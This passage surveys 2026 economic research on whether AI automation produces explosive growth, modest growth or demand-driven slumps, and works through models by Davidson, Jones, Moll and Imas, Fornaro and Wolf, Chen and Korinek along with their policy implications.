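A research loop that fades by itself may keep going if the economy around it supplies more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model with several research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware, in which progress in one raises the productivity of the others. Better chips run more AI researchers, for example, and those researchers can work on better chips. Output then feeds back as well. Together with the data collection that Cunningham and colleagues include, that makes three channels:

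- **Research:** AI does part of the research on algorithms and chips, and the results make the next AI researchers cheaper or more capable.
- **Investment in training:** higher output pays for more computing power and data with which to train the next model.
- **Investment in research compute:** higher output pays for chips that run more AI researchers and their experiments.

The economists test whether the channels together are strong enough by arranging all the elasticities in a table, called a matrix, and calculating its dominant eigenvalue. If that number exceeds one, growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Halperin has presented a simple version with only technology and capital, which invented numbers can illustrate.

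| | If technology is 1% higher | If capital is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| New technology per year rises by | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| New capital per year rises by | 1% | 0.4% |

Neither technology nor capital could sustain its growth alone here, since a 1% increase in either raises additions to its own stock by only 0.4%. Together they can. Suppose technology is 1% higher and capital 1.58% higher. New technology then arrives 1.03% faster (0.4 from technology and 0.63 from capital), and new capital 1.63% faster. Each of these increases is 1.03 times the increase in the corresponding stock, so growth accelerates. The factor of 1.03 is the dominant eigenvalue, and 1.58 is the ratio of capital's increase to technology's at which both rows give the same factor. If a 1% increase in capital made new technology arrive 0.3% faster instead of 0.4%, the factor would be 0.95 and growth would fade.

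*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain summary of the paper by the same four economists, reports that testing the condition requires only three kinds of data: the labour share, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

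These shares look implausibly low. In Trammell and Korinek's simpler version, with a single technology sector and Bloom's return of one third, capital would need a weight of about 75% in both production and research, compared with about a third in production today. Most of the difference between the two models' results comes from treating chips and software as separate sectors, where returns to research have historically been far higher. The 13% figure therefore depends heavily on those high returns lasting.

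Davidson and colleagues run an illustrative simulation in which software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere are fully automated, and output reaches infinity within six years. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast. An economy just past the threshold might take many decades to show dramatic growth, and building chips takes factories and power. Korinek, who did this work at the University of Virginia, now heads a research programme at the Anthropic Institute. Halperin and Trammell are also among Cunningham's co-authors, so agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

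The larger caveat concerns a mathematical assumption. Halperin shows that if each 1% of technological progress always adds the same percentage to output, any intelligence explosion brings an economic explosion of the same form. Davidson and colleagues make a similar assumption by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one. Arguments against explosive growth start by assuming a lower elasticity.

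### The tasks that stay expensive

Suppose that tasks making up 20% of an economy's costs become free, while people supply the same amount of everything else. Let *x* be the amount of the cheap tasks compared with before. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output becomes

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/*x*)

times its old level. As *x* grows, the second term vanishes and output settles at 1/0.8, a gain of 25%. At an elasticity of one, output is *x* to the power of 0.2, which has no ceiling. The table gives the rise in total output for these two cases and one in between.

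| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times as much of the cheap tasks | A thousand times as much | Unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 105% | 144% |
| 1 | 58% | 298% | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, the cheap tasks account for only 2.4% of costs instead of 20%, so producing 1% more of them raises output by only 0.024%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". Even if AI then improved another millionfold, output would barely rise.

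In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weak links, the tasks that people still have to do. He uses computers as an example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws on Jones's essay to reach the conclusion in its title.

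Output can rise above the 25% ceiling because the people who did the free tasks can move to the others. If they spread evenly over the other 80% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 25% more labour and output rises by 56% in total. Automation can also continue. In the model that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion and his co-authors, output keeps growing exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and there are plenty of machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, taking over 2% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 4% a year, 5% gives about 11%, and 12% gives about 29%. At an elasticity of 0.8, taking over 2% a year is enough for growth above 10%.

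So very fast growth is still possible despite bottlenecks, but it depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Making AI better at tasks it can already do adds little to growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, studied American growth over past decades to find out how fast that process has run. They attribute about half of that growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. Machines' productivity rose at least five percentage points a year faster than workers', so each task that moved from people to machines began to improve faster. Their key assumption is that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, the ones with the highest labour costs. If AI first takes over tasks on which firms spend little, estimates based on this history would overstate AI's effect.

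Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures, one in which AI continues the pattern of the private business sector and one in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer sector has. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper that put output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps visible some time after 2100. On the fastest path, which assumes "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). So even the economists best known for the weak-links argument don't exclude double-digit growth within 15 years, though it would require the whole economy to automate like the computer industry.

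Bayesian Investor thinks even the fastest path is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they expect machines to take over work sooner than Jones allows. Davidson and colleagues agree with Jones that bottlenecks are important, but show that sufficiently fast automation of new tasks can overcome their drag on growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that simulated growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them. Epoch's researchers were surprised by how little automation it took.

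Trammell and Korinek argue that people cannot forever invent new tasks that only they can do, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines match all of them, they can do the new tasks as well. New tasks have still offset part of past automation, and counting only today's tasks understates how far off full automation is.

These replies leave open how fast automation would proceed. The fast scenarios assume that machines take over a tenth of the remaining human work every year, which has not happened in any period in the historical record. But past rates come from machines that people had to design for each purpose, so they would not be a good guide to an AI system that learned new jobs from a few examples.

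### Acemoglu's low benchmark

The best-known low estimate leaves out almost all growth dynamics. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked which tasks AI could soon do, what share of output they represent and how much money it would save. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he reasons that AI learns quickly on "easy" tasks, where success is easy to check. On "hard" ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a room of teenagers, it can only imitate the average person. Even on optimistic assumptions, he estimates that only 5% of output is exposed to AI. In his account, workers who lose easy tasks move into health care, education and skilled trades, where AI helps little.

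This calculation allows only small gains. If AI cut the cost of the exposed work by 15%, a figure chosen here for illustration, output would rise by about 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Even if the work became free, output would rise by only about 5%, before any workers moved elsewhere.

Other forecasters count tasks and arrive at much higher numbers because they think more tasks are exposed to AI. Cunningham (2025) collects growth forecasts, including one in which generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and raise productivity growth by around 1.5 percentage points a year. Much of the difference comes from the gap between 5% of output and a quarter of work, which is a disagreement about what AI can do more than about growth theory.

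Since 2024, the main change has been in how economists treat that share. Acemoglu held it fixed over the period he studied. Davidson and colleagues let the gains fund more research and more chips, and in their model automating 8% of tasks doubles long-run growth. That is not much more than Acemoglu's 5%, although his figure is a share of output, which is not quite the same measure. His distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than his figure, since recent gains in AI are still largest where a machine can check the answer. His low figure could remain a fair guide for some time if the research loop mostly improves that kind of skill, but it is of little use if the loop turns hard tasks into easy ones.

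### The case for 4 to 5%

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, share the technologists' view that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they call the growth above 10% a year that several AI executives expect "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Their baseline is still more than twice the present rate, and far above anything Acemoglu's method implies.

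Moll and Imas bet that most people would name lower growth rates if they thought about income levels first. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth would also need time to pick up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% a year over the next ten for income to double by year 15.

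This is a useful check, but it relies on intuitions from a world growing at 2% a year. Two centuries of such growth make people about 50 times as rich, which would also have seemed implausible in 1750. Trammell and Korinek point out that steady growth is a recent anomaly and that the growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution.

Moll and Imas say that five assumptions must all hold for double-digit growth. They accept that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth, but argue that the real world is unlikely to meet its conditions.

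**Fast automation across the economy.** Moll and Imas say that technology affects GDP with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy. They also object to comparing AI with a million new workers, because new workers can go wherever they are needed, while AI that can do only certain tasks is concentrated on those. Davidson and colleagues would answer that automating a small share of tasks is enough, but that assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one. If the elasticity is below one, automation has to be broad, and Moll and Imas's objection is well founded.

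**Continued spending on what AI automates.** If software becomes nearly free and people spend their money on nurses instead, software's share of GDP shrinks, even if far more of it is produced. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", for which the buyer values dealing with a person. Korinek himself expects people to remain in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Whether these would hold back growth for long depends on what share of their income people would spend on them as they got richer, which Trammell and Korinek say economic theory cannot determine. People still buy horses and sailboats despite mass production, but that spending has not grown with the economy.

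**No destructive cyber incidents.** Jones warns that the weak-links argument also means damaging one link can be very costly. Someone could use AI with superhuman programming skill to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, which could wipe out years of gains. But a year without such an attack is hardly a reason to expect 4% growth that year.

**Explosive technological progress.** AI would have to automate research, and progress would have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Current estimates suggest that the research loop inside AI companies is still too weak to sustain itself, and that returns to research are lower elsewhere in the economy. Davidson and colleagues reply that investment can make up the difference. A stronger objection to the claim that all five assumptions must hold is that Trammell and Korinek's first result doesn't need this one. If machines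 could do all the work, the economy could grow by 10% or more just by building more of them. But it is hard to see how machines would become that capable within 15 years without very rapid research, so the assumption may still be necessary in practice.

**Buyers and investment.** Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Growth theorists usually explain the investment through saving. The return on machines sets the interest rate, and if machines keep improving, the reward for saving rises so steeply that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, they save enough to keep growth accelerating. Automation also moves income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But this explanation assumes that firms turn all saving into new machines and that people buy everything the economy can produce.

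Moll and Imas also note that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, so people could gain more than the growth figures show. They have bet money that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 12% in 2032 would refute their claim about double-digit growth, but they could still win the bet.

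## Models of demand and employment: can productivity gains shrink an economy?

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, drops the growth models' assumption that all output finds a buyer. If AI does most of the work and wages collapse, there may be too few buyers for the extra output. Firms that expect weak sales may then invest and produce less, and the economy could shrink even though it is able to make more than ever. Imas raises this as a question and doesn't forecast it. In 2026 several researchers built models in which a productivity gain can shrink the economy, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions about the central bank, new jobs for displaced workers and who owns the machines.

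### Where the saved wages go

In the earlier example, a firm saves 100 dollars in wages and spending falls by 50, because the workers would have spent 90 and the owners spend only 40. These proportions are close to the estimates cited in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which are that people spend 85 cents of each extra dollar of wages and 30 to 40 cents of each extra dollar of income from capital. But the firm, its workers or the government can make up the lost spending, as the table shows. The table assumes that customers, like workers, spend 90% of any money they save.

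| What happens after the firm saves 100 dollars in wages | Change in total spending |
|---|---|
| Owners keep all of it | −50 |
| Owners keep half, and customers get the other half through lower prices | −25 |
| Customers get all of it through lower prices | 0 |
| Owners keep it, and the firm invests 50 that they would have saved | 0 |
| Owners keep it, and the workers find new jobs at 56% of their old pay | 0 |
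| Owners keep it, and the government taxes them 50 and gives the money to the workers | −25 |
| Owners keep it, and the government borrows 56 and gives the money to the workers | 0 |

New jobs at little more than half the old pay are enough to fill the spending gap, because the workers now produce something extra while AI does their old work. Taxing owners to pay workers does less per dollar, because each dollar moved raises workers' spending by 90 cents but cuts owners' spending by 40 cents. The government would therefore have to move the whole 100 dollars to fill a gap of 50 dollars.

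If no other spending replaces the lost 50, total spending falls by more than 50, because that money was income for shops, landlords and their staff, who now spend less too. If they cut their spending by 60 cents for every dollar of income they lose, spending falls by another 30, then 18, and so on, for a total of 125 including the first 50. Economists call this the multiplier. Each round is smaller than the last, so the fall levels off. A collapse needs something more, such as firms that respond to weak sales by replacing even more workers.

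### Displacement and reinstatement

The hardest of these responses to predict is whether the workers find new jobs, and at what pay. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of tasks from people to machines *displacement* and the creation of new tasks for people *reinstatement*. Chen's examples of reinstatement include people who oversee AI systems, and cheaper legal or financial advice that reaches customers who could not afford it before. Historically the two forces have roughly balanced. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work hasn't always kept pace.

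Automation also raises productivity, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises real wages only if AI and labour are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Labour's share of income falls under a much weaker condition, whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds one. A demand shortfall requires only a fall in that share, so it can happen even if nobody's hourly pay falls.

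### A slump or a boom, depending on the central bank

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show this in a small model of a whole economy. At first, people do 60 of every 100 tasks and machines do the other 40. Firms spend the same amount on each task, so workers receive 60% of income. Then AI lets machines do three more tasks, and firms automate them because machines are cheaper. Workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of households, the capitalists, own the machines. They enjoy holding wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so firms employ fewer people when sales are weak.

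If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant, output can fall. Workers spend all their wages, so firms can sell the rest of their output only if capitalists consume or invest it. At an unchanged interest rate, the model allows only one level of capitalist spending, 40 if output was initially 100, and capital income must equal it. Once machines do 43% of the tasks, capital income is 43% of output, so output falls to 93, because 43% of 93 is 40.

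The table compares this slump with what happens if the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone in work. The task shares and the two output results come from Fornaro and Wolf. Their paper doesn't report the other rows, which follow from its equations and parameter values.

| | Before AI | After AI, real interest rate held fixed | After AI, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
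| Workers' share of income | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Output per worker | 100 | 107 | 110 |

In the slump, output per worker rises by 7% while output falls by 7%. Real hourly pay rises by about 1%, so the whole loss comes from lost work. If better machines for the same three tasks raised what the economy could produce by 20%, actual output would still fall to 93 and even fewer people would have work. This is because actual output depends only on how income is split.

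Each firm gains by automating, whatever other firms do, but when they all automate they lose sales. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". A firm whose costs fall by less than about 7% when it automates ends up selling less than before. Investment doesn't make up for the lost sales, because firms' desire to buy more machines is exactly offset by the prospect of weaker sales.

With full employment, the same change in technology produces a boom, and workers are eventually better off even with a smaller share of income. They are worse off at first because their share shrinks as soon as firms automate, but most of the extra output comes only after firms have built the machines. Investment therefore drives the early growth while consumption dips.

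Fornaro and Wolf say that they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome, and that their numbers are highly speculative. It would be very strange for a central bank to do nothing while employment fell by 13%, so the fixed-rate case is best read as a measure of how much policy would have to offset. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out one way AI could raise spending. If people expected much faster growth, firms would invest more now and capitalists would consume more. This is the case that matters most if AI research becomes self-sustaining, and it works against a slump.

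### What the accounting identity settles

A common objection to all of this is that it violates national accounting. Responding to Citrini Research's fictional account of an AI-driven crisis, Citadel Securities (2026) argued that total output equals total spending by definition, so productivity and measured output cannot surge while aggregate demand collapses.

This is correct, but it does not rule out a slump, because the identity applies to what an economy actually produces, not to what it could produce with everyone in work. In the fixed-rate column of the table, output and spending are both 93, so the identity holds even though 13% fewer people are employed. Productivity can surge while spending falls, provided output falls as well. Even a boom without buyers can last for a few months, because national accountants count unsold goods as investment in inventories. Firms would then cut production,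 and the boom would turn into a slump.

Citadel Securities' second argument rests on behaviour rather than definitions. Owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do, but firms can invest what is left, so spending would stay low only if investment and redistribution both failed for a long time. The firm has a good point about persistence, but it overstates what a crisis would require. It says that a lasting shortfall in spending would take near-total replacement of labour, together with faster adoption, no fiscal response, negligible investment and unlimited growth in computing power. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, replacing labour in 3% of tasks is enough to cause one if policy stays passive.

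Consumption makes up about 68% of US output, so a 5% fall in consumption, like the one in the recession of 2007 to 2009, would reduce output by about 3.4%. In February 2026 Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2% of output, or $650 billion. To offset that loss by itself, AI investment would have to grow to about 5.4% of output, or more if some of the money bought imported equipment, which adds to production abroad. Investment could grow that much, but no definition guarantees that it would.

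### Why foresight might not help

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a game between competing firms to show why executives would automate even if they could see a slump coming. Suppose ten firms share a market. A worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30. Each worker spends 90 on the ten firms' products and has no other income after losing the job. A firm that replaces one worker saves 70 and loses only its tenth of the 90, so it gains 61. But its nine rivals each do the same, and the firm loses another 9 in sales each time, or 81 in total. Every firm ends up 20 worse off for each job it automates.

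Knowing this doesn't change a firm's decision, because if it holds back it still loses the 81 and also gives up the 61. An agreement to hold back together wouldn't work either, since each firm does better by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the general version, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms stop somewhere short of replacing everybody. The number of jobs they automate beyond what would maximise their joint profit, as a share of the workforce, is

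ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

where ℓ is the spending that the industry loses with each automated job, *N* is the number of firms and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist has *N* = 1 and no excess, because it bears the whole loss itself. More competition makes the problem worse. With many firms, AI at 30% of the cost of a worker, workers who spend half their income in the industry and displaced workers who recover 30% of their pay, firms automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them jointly.

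Excess automation disappears if displaced workers find equally good work. If they find better-paid work, firms automate too little, because automation then creates customers for all firms and the firm that automates gets only part of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case unlikely, because displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in past episodes.

The model explains the incentive clearly but is weaker evidence of a coming slump. Call-centre workers spend next to nothing on call centres, so laying them off barely reduces demand in that industry. Across the whole economy, workers do spend most of their income on what firms make, but demand also depends on owners' spending and the central bank's response, and the basic version includes neither. In an extension, capital income flows back into spending, and an excess reportedly remains. Output also doesn't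 fall in the basic version, because weaker demand lowers the price and buyers get the same goods for less. The calculation of losses counts workers' incomes and owners' profits but leaves out buyers' gains from the lower price.

### A displacement spiral

Chen, who works in electrical engineering at New York University, adds the feature that could turn a shortfall into a collapse. He calls his work a stress test and not a forecast. In his model, three things move the labour share each year:

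- **Direct displacement:** AI takes over tasks. This effect depends on how fast AI improves and on how much of it firms have adopted.
- **Feedback from weak sales:** when sales fall short of what firms expected, their margins shrink and they replace more workers to cut costs.
- **Reinstatement:** new tasks for people push the share back up.

If reinstatement always exceeds displacement, the labour share holds or rises. If displacement is stronger but AI improves slowly enough, the share settles at a lower level. Above a threshold rate of AI improvement, each fall in spending triggers enough new automation to cause a larger fall, and the share falls to zero in finite time.

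The threshold is

(1 − *βc*) / *βc* × *f′* × (1 + *ρ* / (*d f′*))

where *β* is the strength of the feedback, *c* the part of wages that workers spend, *f′* the sensitivity of displacement to AI progress, *d* the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated and *ρ* the rate of reinstatement. With Chen's values (0.3 for *β*, 0.85 for *c* and 0.15 for *f′*), the threshold is a growth rate in AI capability of about 44% a year, and reinstatement at his baseline rate hardly changes it. His "rapid" scenario has 20% and his "extreme" scenario 40%, so by this formula neither is explosive, although he describes the extreme one that way. There is a further problem in the proof. He says that the labour share is stable when direct displacement is not too strong, but in his algebra stronger displacement makes it more stable. The three cases are a sensible way to sort the possibilities. The threshold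 between them isn't reliable.

The threshold would be uncertain even if the algebra were right. If firms reacted half as strongly to weak sales, the formula would put it above 100% a year, and nobody has measured that reaction directly. The feedback also depends on the gap between expected and actual sales, so the spiral stops if firms learn to forecast their sales correctly. In the game between the ten firms, by contrast, perfect foresight changed nothing.

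The simulation results depend heavily on the speed of adoption. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. With the speed Chen chose, it climbs from a tenth to nine tenths of its ceiling in a little over two years. He ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn values, and in the median run new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the ranges from which he drew the values, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

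He also warns of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but doesn't reach people who would spend it. He defines it as output growth minus total wage growth, so if output grows by 5% and wages by 1%, ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. The gap is worth watching, but the name is misleading because output that firms sell has a buyer. When a company spends its profits on chips, for example, the chips are part of GDP and somebody earns the money.

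Chen argues that this gap slows the circulation of money, and notes that the ratio of US output to the money supply has fallen by 36% since 1997. But under his formula, even the whole decline in the labour share since 1960, about 19%, would lower the ratio by only about 14%. Low interest rates can also lower the ratio, because they make people less reluctant to hold money.

His argument is strongest on who loses income. The top fifth of US earners account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the office work that AI is best at. If their incomes fell by 10% and they cut spending in proportion, total consumption would drop by about 5 to 6.5%. Well-off households can live on savings for a while, so a temporary loss of income would reduce consumption by less than this, but a permanent loss might reduce it by that much.

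Debt could add to it. In his example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18% after a 20% pay cut and to 40% after a 30% cut. For this to threaten the banking system, he says, the losses would have to last, hit many borrowers at once and leave them unable to renegotiate their loans.

Falling prices are the main force that could counter the crisis. If AI makes goods cheaper, stagnant wages buy more. Chen accepts that this could weaken or prevent the crisis, but assumes that it doesn't. The effect would fail if firms kept the savings as profit, if households spent mostly on things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as housing and health care, or if they owed fixed mortgage payments, which don't fall with prices.

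### Losses without a shortage of buyers

Automation can also leave people with less to spend in an economy where prices adjust freely and everything finds a buyer. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in skill and wealth and cannot insure themselves against losing their skills. In the paper's adverse scenario, firms automate because it is profitable, and the economy ends up with lower consumption and less capital than if no firm had automated.

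Bayraktar's assumptions explain why. At the level of automation that firms choose, about half the maximum, productivity is only about 9% higher. But low-skilled workers have lost about 80% of their paid tasks and have less chance of moving up to skilled work, and machines and buildings wear out or become obsolete at 18.5% a year instead of 6%. He calls this a stress test, not a central estimate. When he reverses only one of these assumptions, so that AI helps low-skilled workers move up, consumption and output rise substantially at the same level of automation. In a second scenario with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, everything rises. A rough comparison with US data places the US near the boundary between the two scenarios.

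That doesn't settle which side of the boundary the US is on, but it matters for policy. If the loss comes from obsolete factories and workers stuck in worse jobs, a central bank has no missing demand to restore.

### What policy can do, and where it may fail

When the problem is too little spending, lower interest rates are the quickest remedy because they encourage firms to invest and capitalists to consume instead of saving. But they may raise inflation before everyone is back in work. With fewer tasks for people to do, full employment can require lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay, real wages fall through higher prices. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, inflation jumps at first and then settles slightly below target. A central bank that refused to accept any extra inflation would have to accept unemployment instead. This trade-off is worst with what Acemoglu and Restrepo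 call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without raising productivity much.

Interest rates may also hit their lower limit. In the same model, the return on capital that keeps everyone employed eventually falls from 5.5% to about 4.7%. Safe bonds pay about 5 percentage points less than capital, so their rate has to fall from 0.5% to slightly below zero. Fornaro and Wolf assume that it can't, and the economy gets stuck with weak sales and unemployment. Their assumption is too strict for most central banks, because it limits the real rate in an economy with no inflation in normal times. Most central banks aim for about 2% inflation, which would let the real rate fall to about −2%, low enough in their example. The danger is greater if AI shifts more than 3% of tasks, or if rates are already very low when it does.

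Investment can fill the gap in demand while firms are building machines and data centres. In the full-employment simulation, investment at first more than fills it, so the interest rate has to rise. The gap can return once firms have the machines, because investment falls while workers' share of income stays smaller.

**Transfers** reach the people who spend most. A universal basic income would support sales, but in the game between firms it doesn't change the incentive to automate, because employed and displaced workers receive the same payment. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, since the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the excess automation. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be 81, the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals, and automation would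 stop.

But a transfer may be enough to prevent a slump, which is a separate aim from preventing excess automation. The automation tax would also be hard to set, because the government would need to know how much spending each lost job removes and how quickly workers recover. If they end up in better jobs, the right policy is a subsidy. And if the central bank already keeps everyone employed, much of the loss that the tax is meant to correct disappears.

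Fornaro and Wolf prefer **subsidies for employment**, or cuts in taxes on labour. These make workers cheaper to hire, which holds down prices, and raise workers' incomes, which supports sales. In their simulation, such a subsidy lowers the early inflation and shrinks the later shortfall. When there is no shortfall, however, it reduces investment, because workers consume more and the central bank raises interest rates. The subsidy in their model is funded by a lump-sum tax on capitalists, which doesn't depend on what they earn or own, and real governments have no such tax. Governments also raise much of their revenue from labour taxes, so if they cut those, they would have to replace the revenue with another tax.

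Timing may limit all of these more than design does. Chen estimates that central banks can act within weeks or months and existing unemployment insurance responds almost at once, but new transfer programmes take one to three years and retraining takes three to ten. Fornaro and Wolf assume that half of the shift to machines happens in the first year and half of the remainder in the next. At that pace, a transfer programme that took two years to set up would start paying after three quarters of the shift had happened. Unemployment insurance would fill part of the gap until then, but governments designed it for people who expect to return to similar work.

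## Scenario exercises for 2026 to 2030

Models like Fornaro and Wolf's explain how a slump could happen, but not when it might come or how far AI would have to spread first. Scenario writers supply dates and adoption levels. Because a scenario only works out what follows from its assumptions, two scenarios can contradict each other without either containing a mistake. After Citrini Research published its story of an AI-driven crisis in February 2026, Bloch wrote a companion piece, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, that starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Readers learn most from such a pair by finding the assumption on which the two differ.

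### Three futures from one model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran one model of the US economy with modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that nobody can yet rule out any of them. Charles Jones also made the weak-links argument. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper in September.

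In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. The share of all work that AI performs is the share of tasks it could affect multiplied by how often people use it on them. For mid-2026 the economists put these at 14% and 10%, so AI does about 1.4% of the work. The scenarios differ in how fast that figure rises and in what happens to the people who used to do that work.

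| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where it does | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of this work that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

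Even the modest scenario requires AI's share of work to nearly triple in three and a half years, and the extreme scenario requires it to rise about 21-fold.

In the substantial case, AI does 12% of the work at a gain of 0.45 (the natural logarithm of 1.57), and labour accounts for 60% of costs. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 gives a rise of about 3% in what the economy produces from the same people and machines. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because automated work needs computers and buildings, which makes the capital stock 14% larger. By the paper's figures, roughly two thirds of the extra output comes from this additional capital.

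| Results in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
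| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme case, growth passes 15% in 2030, far above what most growth economists expect. Moll and Imas called growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and on the fastest path in Jones's own work with Tonetti, growth reaches 13% only by 2040.

Unemployment arises because workers move slowly between occupations. When AI takes over tasks, employers want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. The wage falls, but not far enough to keep them all employed, so firms stop replacing people who leave and lay off the remaining surplus. Other occupations need more staff, because a richer economy buys more of what they make, but they advertise only some of the missing jobs each month. Displaced office workers also have more trouble getting those jobs. In normal times, an hour that an unemployed worker spends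 looking in the other group of occupations is only 17% as effective as an hour spent looking in their own. The economists derived this figure from the share of American job-finders who switch groups, about one in seven. They lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. These lower values are guesses, because AI has not yet displaced enough people to estimate them. They have some support in the fact that unemployed managers and professionals take a job outside cognitive work only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for sales and office staff.

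Innovation adds little in this model. The country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI helps research mainly by raising GDP, and the model uses the low return on extra research that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is likely a lower bound, because better ideas never improve AI itself in their model. Any recursive self-improvement is already included in the assumed gains per task. Someone who expects strong self-improvement would therefore need to assume higher gains from the start, and the model can't be used to test that assumption.

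### How much depends on machines and pay

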